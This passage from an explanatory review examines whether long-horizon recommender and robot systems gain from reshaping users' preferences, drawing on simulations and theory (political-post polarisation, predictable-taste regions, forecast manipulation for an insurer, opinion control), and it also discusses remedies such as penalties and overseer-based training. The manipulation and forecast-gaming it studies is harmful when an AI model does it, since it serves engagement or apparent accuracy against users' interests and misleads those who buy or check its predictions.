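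This assumes that moderates are nearly indifferent between the articles on offer. A reader who firmly prefers balanced coverage would be as predictable as any partisan if the system had balanced articles to show. Whether extreme views make people easier to predict therefore depends on the people and the available content, and can't be determined from the mathematics.

### A simulation with a more predictable region

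In 2022, Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose consistency depended on their tastes. They represented tastes and items as directions on a circle. A user rates an item 1 if it points the same way as their taste and −1 if it points the opposite way. The content was spread evenly around the circle and every taste was equally strong, so neither factor made some tastes easier to satisfy than others. But consistency had a small peak of λ = 1 at 80 degrees and a larger one of λ = 4 at 270 degrees.

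The users' tastes started at around 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, the recommender chose one of six mixes of content and the user picked an item from it. The user then came to expect similar content in future, and their taste shifted towards one that would let them enjoy that content more.

The researchers trained two recommenders in the same way, except that one had γ = 0 and the other γ = 0.99. The table shows the average total score over ten steps, out of a possible 10.

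| Whose preferences rate the content | Myopic (γ = 0) | Long-horizon (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The preferences the user would have had with a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender moved users strongly towards the region around 270 degrees. Content there is worth about −0.77 per item by the users' initial tastes, because it is 140 degrees from where they started. With a random recommender, most users drifted towards the nearer peak at 80 degrees. The long-horizon recommender therefore moved users further, against their natural drift, to a region where they chose more reliably. The myopic recommender also moved users towards 270 degrees, but much less. These totals combine early losses with later gains, so we can't use them to calculate c and g separately.

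A recommender can learn this without practising on the users themselves. Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network on 7,500 records of what earlier recommenders had shown and what users had picked, then trained a long-horizon recommender on the network's imitation of users. Tested on the original simulated users, this recommender scored 6.40 by their preferences at each step and −1.24 by their initial preferences. Real platforms already have logs of this kind.

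The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and they warn that real settings may differ. The difference in consistency between regions was an assumption, and users had to pick something at every step, so they couldn't respond by leaving. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a region of more predictable tastes if there is one, but it doesn't show that real people's tastes have such regions. (The researchers also trained recommenders with a penalty for shifting users' preferences, which a later section covers.)

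### Robots that steady their partners

Robotics researchers have deliberately given robots an incentive to make their partners more predictable, because a robot learns more easily when its partner behaves the same way each time. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, give the example of two volleyball players who both hesitate when the ball falls between them. If one player clearly steps back each time, the other learns to go for the ball. The researchers gave a simulated robot a bonus, in addition to its reward for the task, whenever its partner's strategy stayed the same from one round to the next.

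One test closely resembles an investment. A listener has to reach the right landmark, and a speaker names the landmark in a code the listener doesn't know. If the listener passes close to the speaker, the speaker keeps the same code for the next round. Otherwise it picks a new code at random. Passing the speaker requires a detour, which lowers the listener's reward in that round but gives it a chance to learn the code.

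The listener with the bonus learned to make the detour after about 250 rounds and kept making it. It then did far better on the task than every other method, including one that could observe the speaker's current code. LILI, the discounting method that Kim and colleagues compared with theirs, has no such bonus. It started making the detour after about 1,250 rounds, earned less while doing so, and then stopped.

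Like YouTube's viewing-time scores, the bonus immediately rewards a choice for its later benefits, so even a system that is not very patient can learn to influence its partner. The listener also has to make the detour in every round to keep the code from changing.

In a different test, the robot had to get close to a partner that moved between points on a circle. A method that knew the partner's position did as well as the new one without needing to steady the partner. A system gains less from making someone predictable if it can already predict them well. But some incentive remains if Bob's choices are partly random, because even a system that knows his tastes perfectly will lose reward when he picks the wrong song.

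In all seven of their tasks, Wang and colleagues used simulated partners that followed simple rules and responded more reliably than people do. In the driving task, for example, the other driver always learned to let the robot pass on the left if the robot moved over early enough.

### People learn to predict the robot

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when the same person meets the same robot many times. Participants shared a simulated road with an autonomous car that tried to slow them down, for example by merging in front of them. The car chose its actions by assuming that the driver would respond in the best way available. Each person met it 36 times, 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout.

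The 45 people who took part online gave way less often by the end than at the start. The drop was significant on the highway and at the intersection, but at the roundabout they had rarely given way even at the start. The 10 people who drove with a steering wheel and pedals also got further along the road in their last encounters with the autonomous car than in their first. They had practised without it until they reached expert scores, so their progress more likely came from learning how the car behaved than from driving better.

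In a second experiment, the researchers made the robot harder to predict. Eleven people repeatedly crossed a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone flew across their path. One version of the drone always gave way when the person came within a certain distance. The other switched at random between giving way early and late, which left people unsure whether it would avoid them. Each person crossed paths with each version 25 times. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away, and people kept letting it through.

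The ordinary drone backed away more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The drone experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the ordinary drone's influence faded, though it is good evidence that unpredictability increased influence. The driving experiment provides stronger evidence of fading.

Neither experiment measured preferences. The participants wanted to cross the road or the room throughout, and only their guesses about the robot changed. But a recommender's users can also learn how it behaves, and if they do, the gain from influencing them will fade faster, which means a lower ρ in the break-even formula. A system could slow the fading by varying its behaviour, as the drone did. Robot designers usually try to make a machine's intentions easy to read, so this kind of influence conflicts with an ordinary standard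 of good design.

### Making a prediction come true

A platform can also earn money directly from predictability by selling predictions of what its users will do. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes how such a platform could make its predictions look more accurate by changing its users' behaviour.

In one invented example, a ride-sharing or social media company wants to sell an insurer forecasts of how much each driver will use its app while driving. It makes forecasts for a sample of drivers and shares them with the insurer. For the next seven days, it varies the number and type of notifications it sends to push each driver's app use towards the forecast. The insurer then compares the forecasts with what the drivers did and finds the forecasts impressively accurate.

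Shmueli and Tafti split the average squared error of a forecast into parts. Without any influence on users, it is

noise + bias² + variance

The noise is how much similar people differ from one another, the bias is how far their true average lies from the average forecast, and the variance is how much the forecast would change if the company had trained its model on different data. When the company influences users, the error becomes

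new noise + (bias + shift)² + variance

where the shift is the average change in users' behaviour. The error is smallest when the shift exactly cancels the bias and the users have become as alike as possible.

Suppose a group of drivers would use the app for an average of 14 minutes a day and the model forecasts 10, so the bias is 4. If the noise is 9 and the variance is 1, the error is 9 + 16 + 1 = 26. Notifications that cut the drivers' app use by 4 minutes reduce the error to 10. If they also made the drivers more alike, so that the noise fell to 4, the error would be 5. If the model had forecast 18 minutes, the company could make the same improvement by getting the drivers to use their phones for 4 more minutes while driving. Its interest in accuracy would then conflict with the insurer's interest in safe drivers.

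The drivers' behaviour has to match the forecast only until the insurer checks it, so this strategy works even if the company's influence wears off the following week. It is therefore easier to profit from than converting Bob. However, the forecasts' accuracy will disappear when the insurer buys forecasts for drivers whom the company hasn't influenced.

Shmueli and Tafti point out that a company could do this unintentionally, if its data science team gave a learning system the goal of minimising forecast error by mistake or without thinking about how the system would achieve it. A model trained on too little data gives erratic forecasts, and pushing people towards them doesn't reduce the variance. The researchers say they offer no new evidence that platforms influence people in this way, but they quote the law professor Frank Pasquale, who worried that a Facebook service for predicting customers'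 loyalty could create "self-fulfilling prophecies".

### When people think an AI system has predicted them

People may change their behaviour merely because they think an AI system has predicted it. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take Boxes A and B or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if a predictor had forecast that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had forecast that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, as participants knew, so taking both boxes always earned $1 more than taking Box B alone.

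The researchers ran four experiments with 1,305 people, and none involved real prediction. In the first, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they believed an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, with 601 participants, 42% to 45% took only Box B with the AI system and 15% did with a random generator. It made no difference whether people had first chatted with an AI system about how they make decisions. The third used stories about situations such as job interviews. People made the equivalent choice in 27% of cases when an AI system had predicted them, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had.

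Believing that a system had predicted their choices changed what many people did, but it made them harder to predict as a group. Guessing that every participant in the second experiment would take both boxes would have been right 85% of the time with the random generator and 55% to 58% of the time with the AI system.

The fourth experiment tested whether behaviour moves towards a prediction over time. Each of 201 people faced the same choice five times and after each round learned what the AI system had predicted. It always predicted Box B alone for half of them and both boxes for the other half. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, although it never changed its predictions. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

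The rise came from the people for whom the system always predicted both boxes. By the last round, the share of them taking only Box B had fallen to 31%, while the other group hardly changed. The payments may explain this pattern just as well as the predictions do. When the system always predicted both boxes, people who took only Box B got nothing, so they had good reason to switch. When it always predicted Box B alone, people who took only Box B got $3 and had less reason to switch. The fourth experiment had no group that received the same payments from a random device, so it can't separate the two explanations.

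If announcing a prediction makes people more likely to fulfil it, a company that earned money from accurate predictions could make people more predictable with almost no investment. But this would work only for some predictions, since people in this experiment moved towards the choice that also paid better.

### Have real systems made people more predictable?

The closest evidence from a live system is about what an algorithm shows people, rather than how it changes them. In a preregistered experiment, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a list of the newest posts. The ranking showed people more posts that were emotionally charged and hostile to their political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. This fits the suggestion by Carey and colleagues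 that an algorithm may gain from emotional users. But the ranking could favour such posts because people already react to them, without changing anyone. Users also didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose, so their engagement was a poor guide to what they wanted.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) compared several recommenders in a simulation of online shopping. Nearly all of them led individuals to buy a wider range of items, while purchases across all customers became less diverse. They had little effect on the 10% of customers who bought least. If real customers behaved this way, each person's next purchase might become harder to guess from their own history but easier to guess from what is popular. However, the simulation measured only diversity, not predictability.

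Researchers can measure predictability itself. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews methods that start from the entropy of a person's past choices, a measure of how irregular they are, and calculate the highest accuracy any algorithm could reach in predicting them. In the example with two songs, Bob's choices have an entropy of 0.84 bits at λ = 1 and 0.13 bits at λ = 4, which limits accuracy to 73% and 98% respectively. The review reports that the limits for predicting users' ratings differ greatly between datasets. This doesn't show that recommenders caused the differences, which may reflect the products or the people.

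The ceiling is more informative than a platform's own accuracy figures, which can rise because the platform has collected more data or improved its model, even if its users haven't changed. The ceiling depends only on users' choices, although those choices depend on what the platform offers. A good test would follow the design of Google's advertising experiments. It would randomly assign users to a long-horizon or a myopic recommender for several months, then show both groups the same items and compare their ceilings. Neither the Twitter experiment nor the shopping simulation made this comparison.

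## What have simulations and live systems shown about horizon and influence?

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first released in 2021) simulates a recommender of political articles. At each of 30 steps, the recommender chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earns one point if the user clicks. Each user has a click probability for each source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The other four users are a moderate left user, a centrist, and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones.

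One rule lets the recommender change these people. Whenever a left- or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, with that chance capped at 75%. The researchers based this rule on evidence that social media users can become more partisan when they see a lot of content from the other side.

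The recommender was trained by Q-learning with γ = 0.999, so a click at the last step counted for about 97% as much as one at the first. With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying them, mostly by showing centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the users had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but it did not try to shift the centrist user, because the rule gave it no way to do so. It followed the same three phases with users it had not encountered in training.

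The strong left user shows how this fits the break-even rule. Showing one right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks (0.4 − 0.1). If the factor averages 1.1, the chance of a click on each later left-wing post rises by 0.04. The paper specifies only that the factor averages more than 1, so the table covers several values.

| Average factor | Gain per later post (g) | Break-even discount factor (γ*) | Shortest session in which one such post pays |
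|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.008 | 0.97 | 39 steps |
| 1.05 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 17 steps |
| 1.10 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 9 steps |
| 1.20 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 5 steps |

The system's γ of 0.999 is above every threshold, so session length was a tighter limit than discounting. At a factor of 1.02, polarising the user would not have increased total clicks within 30 steps, so the real factor was probably larger. At 1.10, a system that already knew the user would do best to show seven right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing ones. That plan gets about 18 clicks, compared with 12 for showing only left-wing posts.

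Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their system with a random recommender and with a simple rule that recommends at random for ten steps, then sticks to the source with the most clicks per post. The simple rule earned about as much as the trained system. The researchers take this as a sign that safer policies were available, and find it worrying that training kept producing the polarising one. But the simple rule also influences users, and part of its success may come from polarising them by accident. About a third of its random posts come from the opposing side, and at a factor of 1.10, three or four such posts would raise the strong left user's click rate from 40% to about 55%.

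Whether that counts against the simple rule depends on the definition. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits user tampering if it would have learned a different policy in a world where its recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. The simple rule would be the same in both worlds, so it doesn't exploit user tampering, although it does change people. A system that learned to avoid clickbait because clickbait destroys trust does exploit it, since the system would have had no reason to avoid clickbait in the other world. The definition that Carroll and colleagues use for Bob is based on a system's effects rather than its strategy.

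The researchers did not vary γ. The 2022 simulation with a more predictable region of tastes compared the same recommender trained at γ = 0 and γ = 0.99, which made it possible to attribute the difference to patience. Here we have to infer the effect of patience from the arithmetic instead. A myopic system would have no reason to show the strong left user a right-wing post, except to learn what kind of user they were, because the post brings less immediate reward.

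### Influence as the stated goal

Users became more partisan in that simulation because partisanship brought clicks. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by it, examines what would happen if a designer set out to change users' beliefs. The simulated users have a position on a political spectrum and may stop using the service. The thesis draws on a model in which content can pull a user's opinion closer or push it away. Sparr rewarded some recommenders for polarising users and others for depolarising them, then compared them with a random recommender, a baseline and one with no incentive to manipulate. The comparison covered clicks, the share of users who left and the shift in beliefs.

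Rewarding a system for the change itself reduces what it gives up to influence a user. If a designer gave the earlier recommender a bonus worth 0.3 clicks for every right-wing post it showed to the strong left user, c would fall to zero and even a myopic system would lose nothing by polarising that user. A short horizon would then no longer protect the user. Sparr presents the work as a warning about future use and does not argue that platforms do this now.

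### Controllers that foresee opinion change

Engineers have studied the same problem using control theory, the study of how to steer a system that changes over time, as a thermostat steers the temperature of a room. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) compares a controller that predicts how opinions will change with one that does not.

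In their model, an opinion is a number from 0 to 1. It changes by the same kind of weighted average as in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, with the person's initial opinion in place of the innate one. The system shows everyone the same item, as a television channel does, and loses engagement in proportion to the squared distance between the item and each person's opinion. The myopic controller always shows the average of current opinions, which is the best choice for the present step. The far-sighted controller has an exact model of how opinions change. It plans 50 steps ahead and replans at every step, and each plan must end at the resting point with the lowest possible loss.

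The weight on initial opinions limits what either controller can do. Suppose a person gives a weight of 0.72 to their current opinion, 0.18 to the item and 0.1 to their initial opinion of 0.7. Always showing items at 0 would eventually move their opinion to 0.25, and always showing items at 1 would move it to 0.89. A system could not move it past either point, however long its horizon.

Sprenger and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 20 people for 50 steps, with random starting opinions and random networks. The far-sighted controller did better than the myopic one every time, but only slightly. The two moved people by similar amounts, measured against where each person would have settled without a recommender. In the most thinly connected networks, the average shift was only 0.5%. The largest was 92.5% with the far-sighted controller and 91.6% with the myopic one, so large influence did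 not require foresight in this model.

Planning further ahead made more difference in a case that the researchers designed to show its effect. Five moderates start with opinions between 0.59 and 0.83 and are fairly open to change. A sixth person, a radical, stays at 0 and is ignored by the others. The far-sighted controller ended with a 57% lower loss than the myopic one and moved opinions 24.9% further on average. Both controllers pulled the moderates towards the radical.

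The myopic controller does this as a side effect. The six opinions average 0.585, which is below the opinion of every moderate, so the first item pulls all five down. That lowers the average, so the next item is lower still. The far-sighted controller has a reason to speed this up, because the loss shrinks as the moderates approach the radical. If all the moderates are at m, the best single item is at 5m/6 and the loss is 5m²/6.

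Speeding it up can add very little to the current loss. Showing an item a distance x below the average adds 6x², so halving the shift quarters the added loss. Suppose the moderates are at 0.7 and move a fifth of the distance that the item moves. Showing an item 0.05 below the average then adds 0.015 to the current loss and, if the change lasts, reduces the loss at every later step by about 0.012, which gives a γ* of about 0.56. For an item 0.01 below the average, γ* is only about 0.2, and it keeps falling as the shift shrinks. As with the firm that chooses how much goodwill to hold, lower patience weakens the influence but doesn't remove it.

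The 57% figure compares only the end points, so it leaves out whatever the far-sighted controller gave up along the way. It also depends on perfect knowledge of the network. Sprenger and colleagues think a real far-sighted controller, which would have to guess who influences whom, might do worse than the myopic one.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, a May 2026 tutorial by De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, includes a simpler model in which a recommender influences users without giving up any immediate reward. Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, and the recommender shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. Each item moves the user's opinion a fixed share of the way towards it. If that share is 10%, someone who starts at 0.6 reaches 0.86 after ten items and eventually approaches 1, while someone who starts at 0.4 approaches 0. The system considers only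 the current step, yet it moves people who started close together to opposite extremes.

De Pasquale and colleagues measure engagement, for simplicity, as the user's opinion multiplied by the item's stance, so a user who sees only content at 0 produces no engagement. A system that maximised this measure would show everybody content at 1 and pull the whole population the same way. The polarisation in this model therefore comes from the matching rule. When they simulated 100 users over 30 steps, polarisation and engagement both fell as they increased the share of random items.

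### When rewarding engagement leaves no best policy

*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, March 2026) designs recommendation systems that add up results over an infinite horizon without discounting. In its model, neighbours, inner beliefs, views on related topics and recommendations all influence a person's opinion on each topic. The system gains engagement when a recommendation points the same way as the person's opinion, and gains more when both are stronger. It is penalised for extreme opinions, for moving people away from where they would have settled on their own, for strong recommendations, and for showing neighbours different things.

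A single person with one topic is enough to see what can go wrong. Let x be the person's opinion, with 0 as their inner belief, and let u be the strength of the recommendation. Suppose the system's reward at each moment is

Exu − 1.4x² − 1.5u²

where E is the weight on engagement. For any given opinion, the best recommendation is Ex/3, which leaves a reward of x²(E²/6 − 1.4). If E is below about 2.90, this is negative for every opinion except 0, so the system has no reason to make the person more extreme. Mariano and Frasca prove a general version of this condition for whole networks. Below the limit, the best policy always exists and opinions settle.

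Above the limit, the guarantee no longer holds. In this example, there is no best policy once E exceeds about 3.03, a figure that reflects the person's opinion also tending to fade. With a typical strength of inner belief from their work, holding an opinion at x takes a constant recommendation of 1.3x, which earns x²(1.3E − 3.935) at every moment. If E is 4, an opinion of 1 earns about 1.3, one of 2 about 5.1 and one of 10 about 127. A more extreme opinion always earns more, so no policy is best. The one-off loss from moving the opinion there doesn't matter, because the earnings are added up over an endless future.

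The limit on E is lower here when the system is more patient, because discounting affects the calculation in the same way as opinions fading faster. If the system gave a weight of 0.61 to a reward one unit of time later, the limit would rise from 3.03 to about 3.23.

Their March paper gives three examples outside the safe range, each with one person and two topics. In the first, a best policy exists but lets the person's opinions grow without limit. In the second, no policy is best, because the system can always do better. In the third, engagement exactly cancels the penalties, so the system amplifies what the person already thinks and their opinions again grow without limit.

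*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, July 2026) adds a penalty for recommendations that are far from a person's current opinion. A system can still move someone a long way while staying close to their opinion at every step, and the penalty does little to raise the limit on E. With the weights above, the guaranteed limit is 2.898 without the penalty and cannot exceed 2.9 however heavy the penalty is.

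A third paper, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, September 2026), assumes that the weights are inside the safe range and works out how to build the controller. Its example has 20 people in four communities, three topics, and an engagement weight of 0.6, about a fifth of the limit. It compares a controller that uses everyone's opinions with two that use only those of nearby groups, and does not test an engagement weight above the limit.

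In all of this work, opinions can grow without bound, which real opinions presumably can't. If the model kept them between fixed limits, as Sprenger and colleagues do, people's opinions in the runaway cases would end up at one of the limits. The result also depends on how heavily the objective weights engagement, so a developer could keep a very patient system in the safe range by giving engagement a low weight.

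### Users who change slowly

The simulated people so far change within a few dozen steps. Real people can take much longer, which raises the discount factor needed for a system to gain from changing them. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019), by Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues at Google, illustrates the problem with a model of two kinds of content: "Chocolate", which appeals now but lowers satisfaction with the service, and "Kale", which is duller but raises it. Engagement is 8 times the user's satisfaction for Chocolate and 2 times for Kale. Satisfaction lies between 0 and 1 and depends on what the user has seen, with each past item counting for 10% less at every step.

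Suppose a user's satisfaction starts at 0.5, so that Chocolate earns 4 at the first step and Kale earns 1. If the system shows only Chocolate, satisfaction falls to about 0.08 and each Chocolate item earns about 0.6. If it shows only Kale, satisfaction rises to about 0.92 and each Kale item earns about 1.85. Kale earns more per step after eight steps and more in total after 24. With discounting, showing only Kale earns more than showing only Chocolate when the discount factor γ is above about 0.94. A system could do better than either by switching to Chocolate once satisfaction is high. Most people would prefer the patient system here, since it invests in users' satisfaction.

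Mladenov and colleagues point out that this model is far faster than the real thing. They estimate that a recommender's effects on people can build up over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. Suppose that a system gives up c at every step for as long as it pursues a change, and that the change is worth g per step when complete. At each step, a share v of what remains of the change takes place. The net value is

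−c/(1 − γ) + g[1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − v))]

which is above zero when γ is above

γ* = c / (c + v(g − c))

| Share of the remaining change per step (v) | γ* if g = 2c | γ* if g = 11c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.9990 | 0.990 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.9990 |

If someone sees 100 items a day and a change takes about three months to build up, v is roughly 0.0001. A system with γ = 0.99 per item would ignore the change even if it were worth 11 times what the system gave up. The required patience is less extreme than it looks, because for this user 0.9999 per item is the same as 0.99 per day, while 0.99 per item is only about 0.37 per day.

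A high γ may still not be enough. Each recommendation changes a slow user so little that two items differ only slightly in long-run value, and random variation in people's behaviour hides the difference. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the system's estimate of satisfaction, Q-learning could hardly distinguish Chocolate from Kale except when satisfaction was very high. They then made the system repeat each choice several times in a row so that the differences would accumulate. They tested blocks of three and five repeats at γ = 0.95 and 0.99, and at 0.99 the repetition improved results by nearly a factor of two. An artificial penalty for switching between the two kinds of content helped less.

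The method makes it easier to learn any slow effect on people, whether or not they would welcome it. Mladenov and colleagues openly want recommenders to influence users, for example by creating new interests and raising satisfaction.

*Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pantea, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, found a similar difficulty with simulated users whose interests shift as they consume content. At each step, the user picks one item from a list or skips it, and the system's reward is the time they spend. Pantea compared two versions of deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate what each action is worth. The version that values each item on a list separately did 10.57% better than the one that values whole lists. With a moderate discount factor, neither gave up immediate engagement for more engagement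 later.

The break-even rule predicts this if γ was below the threshold. We would also see it if γ was high enough but the algorithms could not learn the slow effect, as with the noisy Chocolate and Kale. A developer who sees a recommender behave myopically can't tell which explanation is right without changing γ or the training method.

### What hand-built users can establish

A simulation with invented users can show that an incentive follows from a set of assumptions, and that an ordinary training method will find and act on it. It can't show how large c, g and ρ are for real people, because the researchers chose those values. The recommender of political posts polarised its users because a rule made opposing posts polarising. If opposing posts had moderated users instead, showing those posts would have reduced later clicks, and the same system would have avoided them. Kasirzadeh and Evans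 used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, unlike the deep versions that large platforms would need. Their result is therefore good evidence about what the objective rewards but weaker evidence about what a commercial system would learn. The model by De Pasquale and colleagues and the one in the Sprenger study both assume that people engage with what they agree with, but, as De Pasquale and colleagues admit, people also engage with content that offends or enrages them.

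### What live systems add

Evidence from real platforms is mainly about how quickly users change. Google's experiments on ads found that users' willingness to click changed over months. Mladenov and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Wilhelm and colleagues at YouTube in which more varied recommendations changed engagement in a similarly slow and persistent way. In both cases people chose what to change and measured the effect on users. The studies show that long-run effects are measurable, but not that a recommender with a long horizon would discover them by itself.

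Researchers also disagree about how many live recommenders have a long horizon. In 2023, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that large platforms such as Facebook had begun to integrate recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. In May 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues described these methods as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. They wrote that the typical recommender still predicts how likely a user is to engage with each item and shows the items with the highest scores. Training for long-term outcomes such as retention is difficult because the data are sparse and the feedback comes late.

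If the 2026 account is right, few feeds today are likely to follow the three-phase strategy of the simulated political recommender. The accidental drift that Sprenger and colleagues found with their myopic controller needs no planning, so it is a more likely source of influence in these feeds. The distinction between planned and accidental influence is not sharp, though, because a score that predicts viewing time over a whole session already includes some future viewing.

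## Can the pay-off from changing preferences be removed, and should it be?

At γ = 0.9, converting Bob is worth 700 points to a system, because it brings later gains of 90 × 0.9/0.1 = 810 after an initial loss of 110. A designer can remove this pay-off by lowering γ below 0.55, raising the initial loss above 810, or reducing the gain from 90 points per step to about 12, with the other two quantities unchanged. Most proposed remedies act mainly on one of these three quantities.

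### Making the system less patient

Lowering γ or shortening the horizon is easy because both are training settings. But a short horizon does not stop clickbait, which is rewarded immediately, and it rules out both useful and harmful long-term planning. MONA, the 2025 method by Farquhar and colleagues, preserves some useful planning by adding an overseer's forecast to each step's reward. Training this way would give a system no incentive to start converting Bob unless the overseer approved of showing him the first piece of conspiracy content. It would also give no incentive for plans too obscure for the overseer to follow, because their steps would earn no extra approval.

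This protection depends on the overseer's foresight, since someone who checks a slow change one step at a time might approve every step. As in the loan-application test, a developer could also undo the protection by scoring each step by its later effects, which here are Bob's own later ratings.

### Making influence more expensive

A penalty for changing someone raises the cost, c. To deter a system from converting Bob, a one-off penalty must be at least 700 points if γ = 0.9 and at least 8,800 if γ = 0.99. The required penalty grows as the system becomes more patient, so one that worked in testing could fail if a developer later raised γ for some other reason.

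A penalty that applies at every step while Bob remains converted is more robust, because 90 points per step is enough to remove the pay-off at any γ. At γ = 0.9, about 78 is enough.

If a system can choose how far to change someone, a penalty proportional to the change makes the change smaller but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example of a taste for cookery videos, a system with γ = 0.91 gave up 1 point per unit to build the taste up to a strength of 100. An additional penalty of 1 point per unit would reduce that strength to 25, and one of 9 points per unit would reduce it to 1.

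In their 2022 simulation of users with a more predictable region of tastes, Carroll and colleagues penalised recommenders during training for moving a user's preferences away from two "safe" courses, without trying to define a bad change. The safe courses were staying as they began and drifting as they would with a random recommender. The recommender's reward for each item was the sum of its ratings by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with the random recommender. The table shows average totals over ten steps.

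| Whose preferences rate the content | Long-horizon, no penalty | Long-horizon, penalty | Myopic, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each step (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.20 |
| The user's initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | 3.61 |
| The preferences the user would have had with a random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 | 3.10 |
| Combined score | 6.33 | 16.05 | 12.90 |

With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both safe courses, but engagement fell by 30%, to below the 5.71 that the myopic recommender achieved without a penalty. The combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05, which is unsurprising because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that score. The loss of engagement is more informative because it shows what a platform would have to give up.

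In Bob's case, this objective would do more than raise c, because it would turn the gain from converting him into a loss at every step. His initial and natural preferences are the same, so each piece of content shown to him after his conversion would score 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, while leaving him alone would score 30.

Carroll and colleagues repeated the penalised training with their learned imitation of users. On the original simulated users, the penalty raised the combined score from 3.36 to 15.52 and lowered engagement from 6.40 to 5.48. The learned model also ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised one's score at 7.17, about twice the true figure, and so understated the problem with the recommender that most needed correcting. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe courses is incomplete, so the penalty will discourage some harmless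 changes.

The size of a penalty matters relative to the reward for engagement. In the networks that Mariano and Frasca studied, a well-behaved best policy is guaranteed if the combined weight on extreme opinions and on departures from people's natural course exceeds

(engagement weight)² / (4 × weight on strong recommendations)

If a developer doubles the weight on engagement, the combined penalty must be four times as large to keep the guarantee.

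A designer could instead set a fixed limit on influence that applies however much the system could gain. Kanwal and Tran propose two limits: a budget for the total difference between a person's preferences and a baseline, and a cap on the difference at any one step. With a budget alone, the system could still convert Bob. Suppose a session has ten steps, the budget is 3, and each step Bob spends converted uses 1 unit. The system could leave him alone for six steps, show him the content at the seventh, and collect 100 points at each of the last three. That would earn 260 points, compared with 100 for leaving him alone throughout, and Bob would end the session converted. The cap would prevent this, because his preferences change completely in one step.

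However, both limits compare average preferences, so a system equally likely to push a moderate person left or right might leave the average unchanged and stay within the limits.

### Changing who does the rating

Under real-time reward, the person rates the later steps after their preferences have changed, so using a different rater could remove g. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare several choices of rater and find problems with all of them.

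Rating everything by the person's initial preferences protects Bob if the system meets him before he is converted. If it meets him afterwards, it will keep him converted and convert him again if he recovers. The researchers call this lock-in. Updating the record of his preferences would not help, because converted Bob would say he wanted to stay as he was.

Lock-in can also lead a system to interfere actively. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person cooking together in a video game, in which the person comes to enjoy whatever task they do. At first the person enjoys only serving dishes. A robot that follows the person's initial preferences would have a reason to stop them from putting an onion in a pot, in case they came to like it, even when adding one would raise the team's score. Under real-time reward, the robot would instead have a reason to block the plates until the person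 took up onions, because each dish needs three onions and adding them therefore offers more chances for enjoyment than serving.

Following a person's initial preferences can even mean changing that person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he was a poet, he would hate it and rate every step at −10. A system that follows his initial preferences would still push him into that life and keep him there.

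Using the preferences a person would have had without the system avoids lock-in when people change on their own. It doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet. It also misses any improvement that would not have happened naturally.

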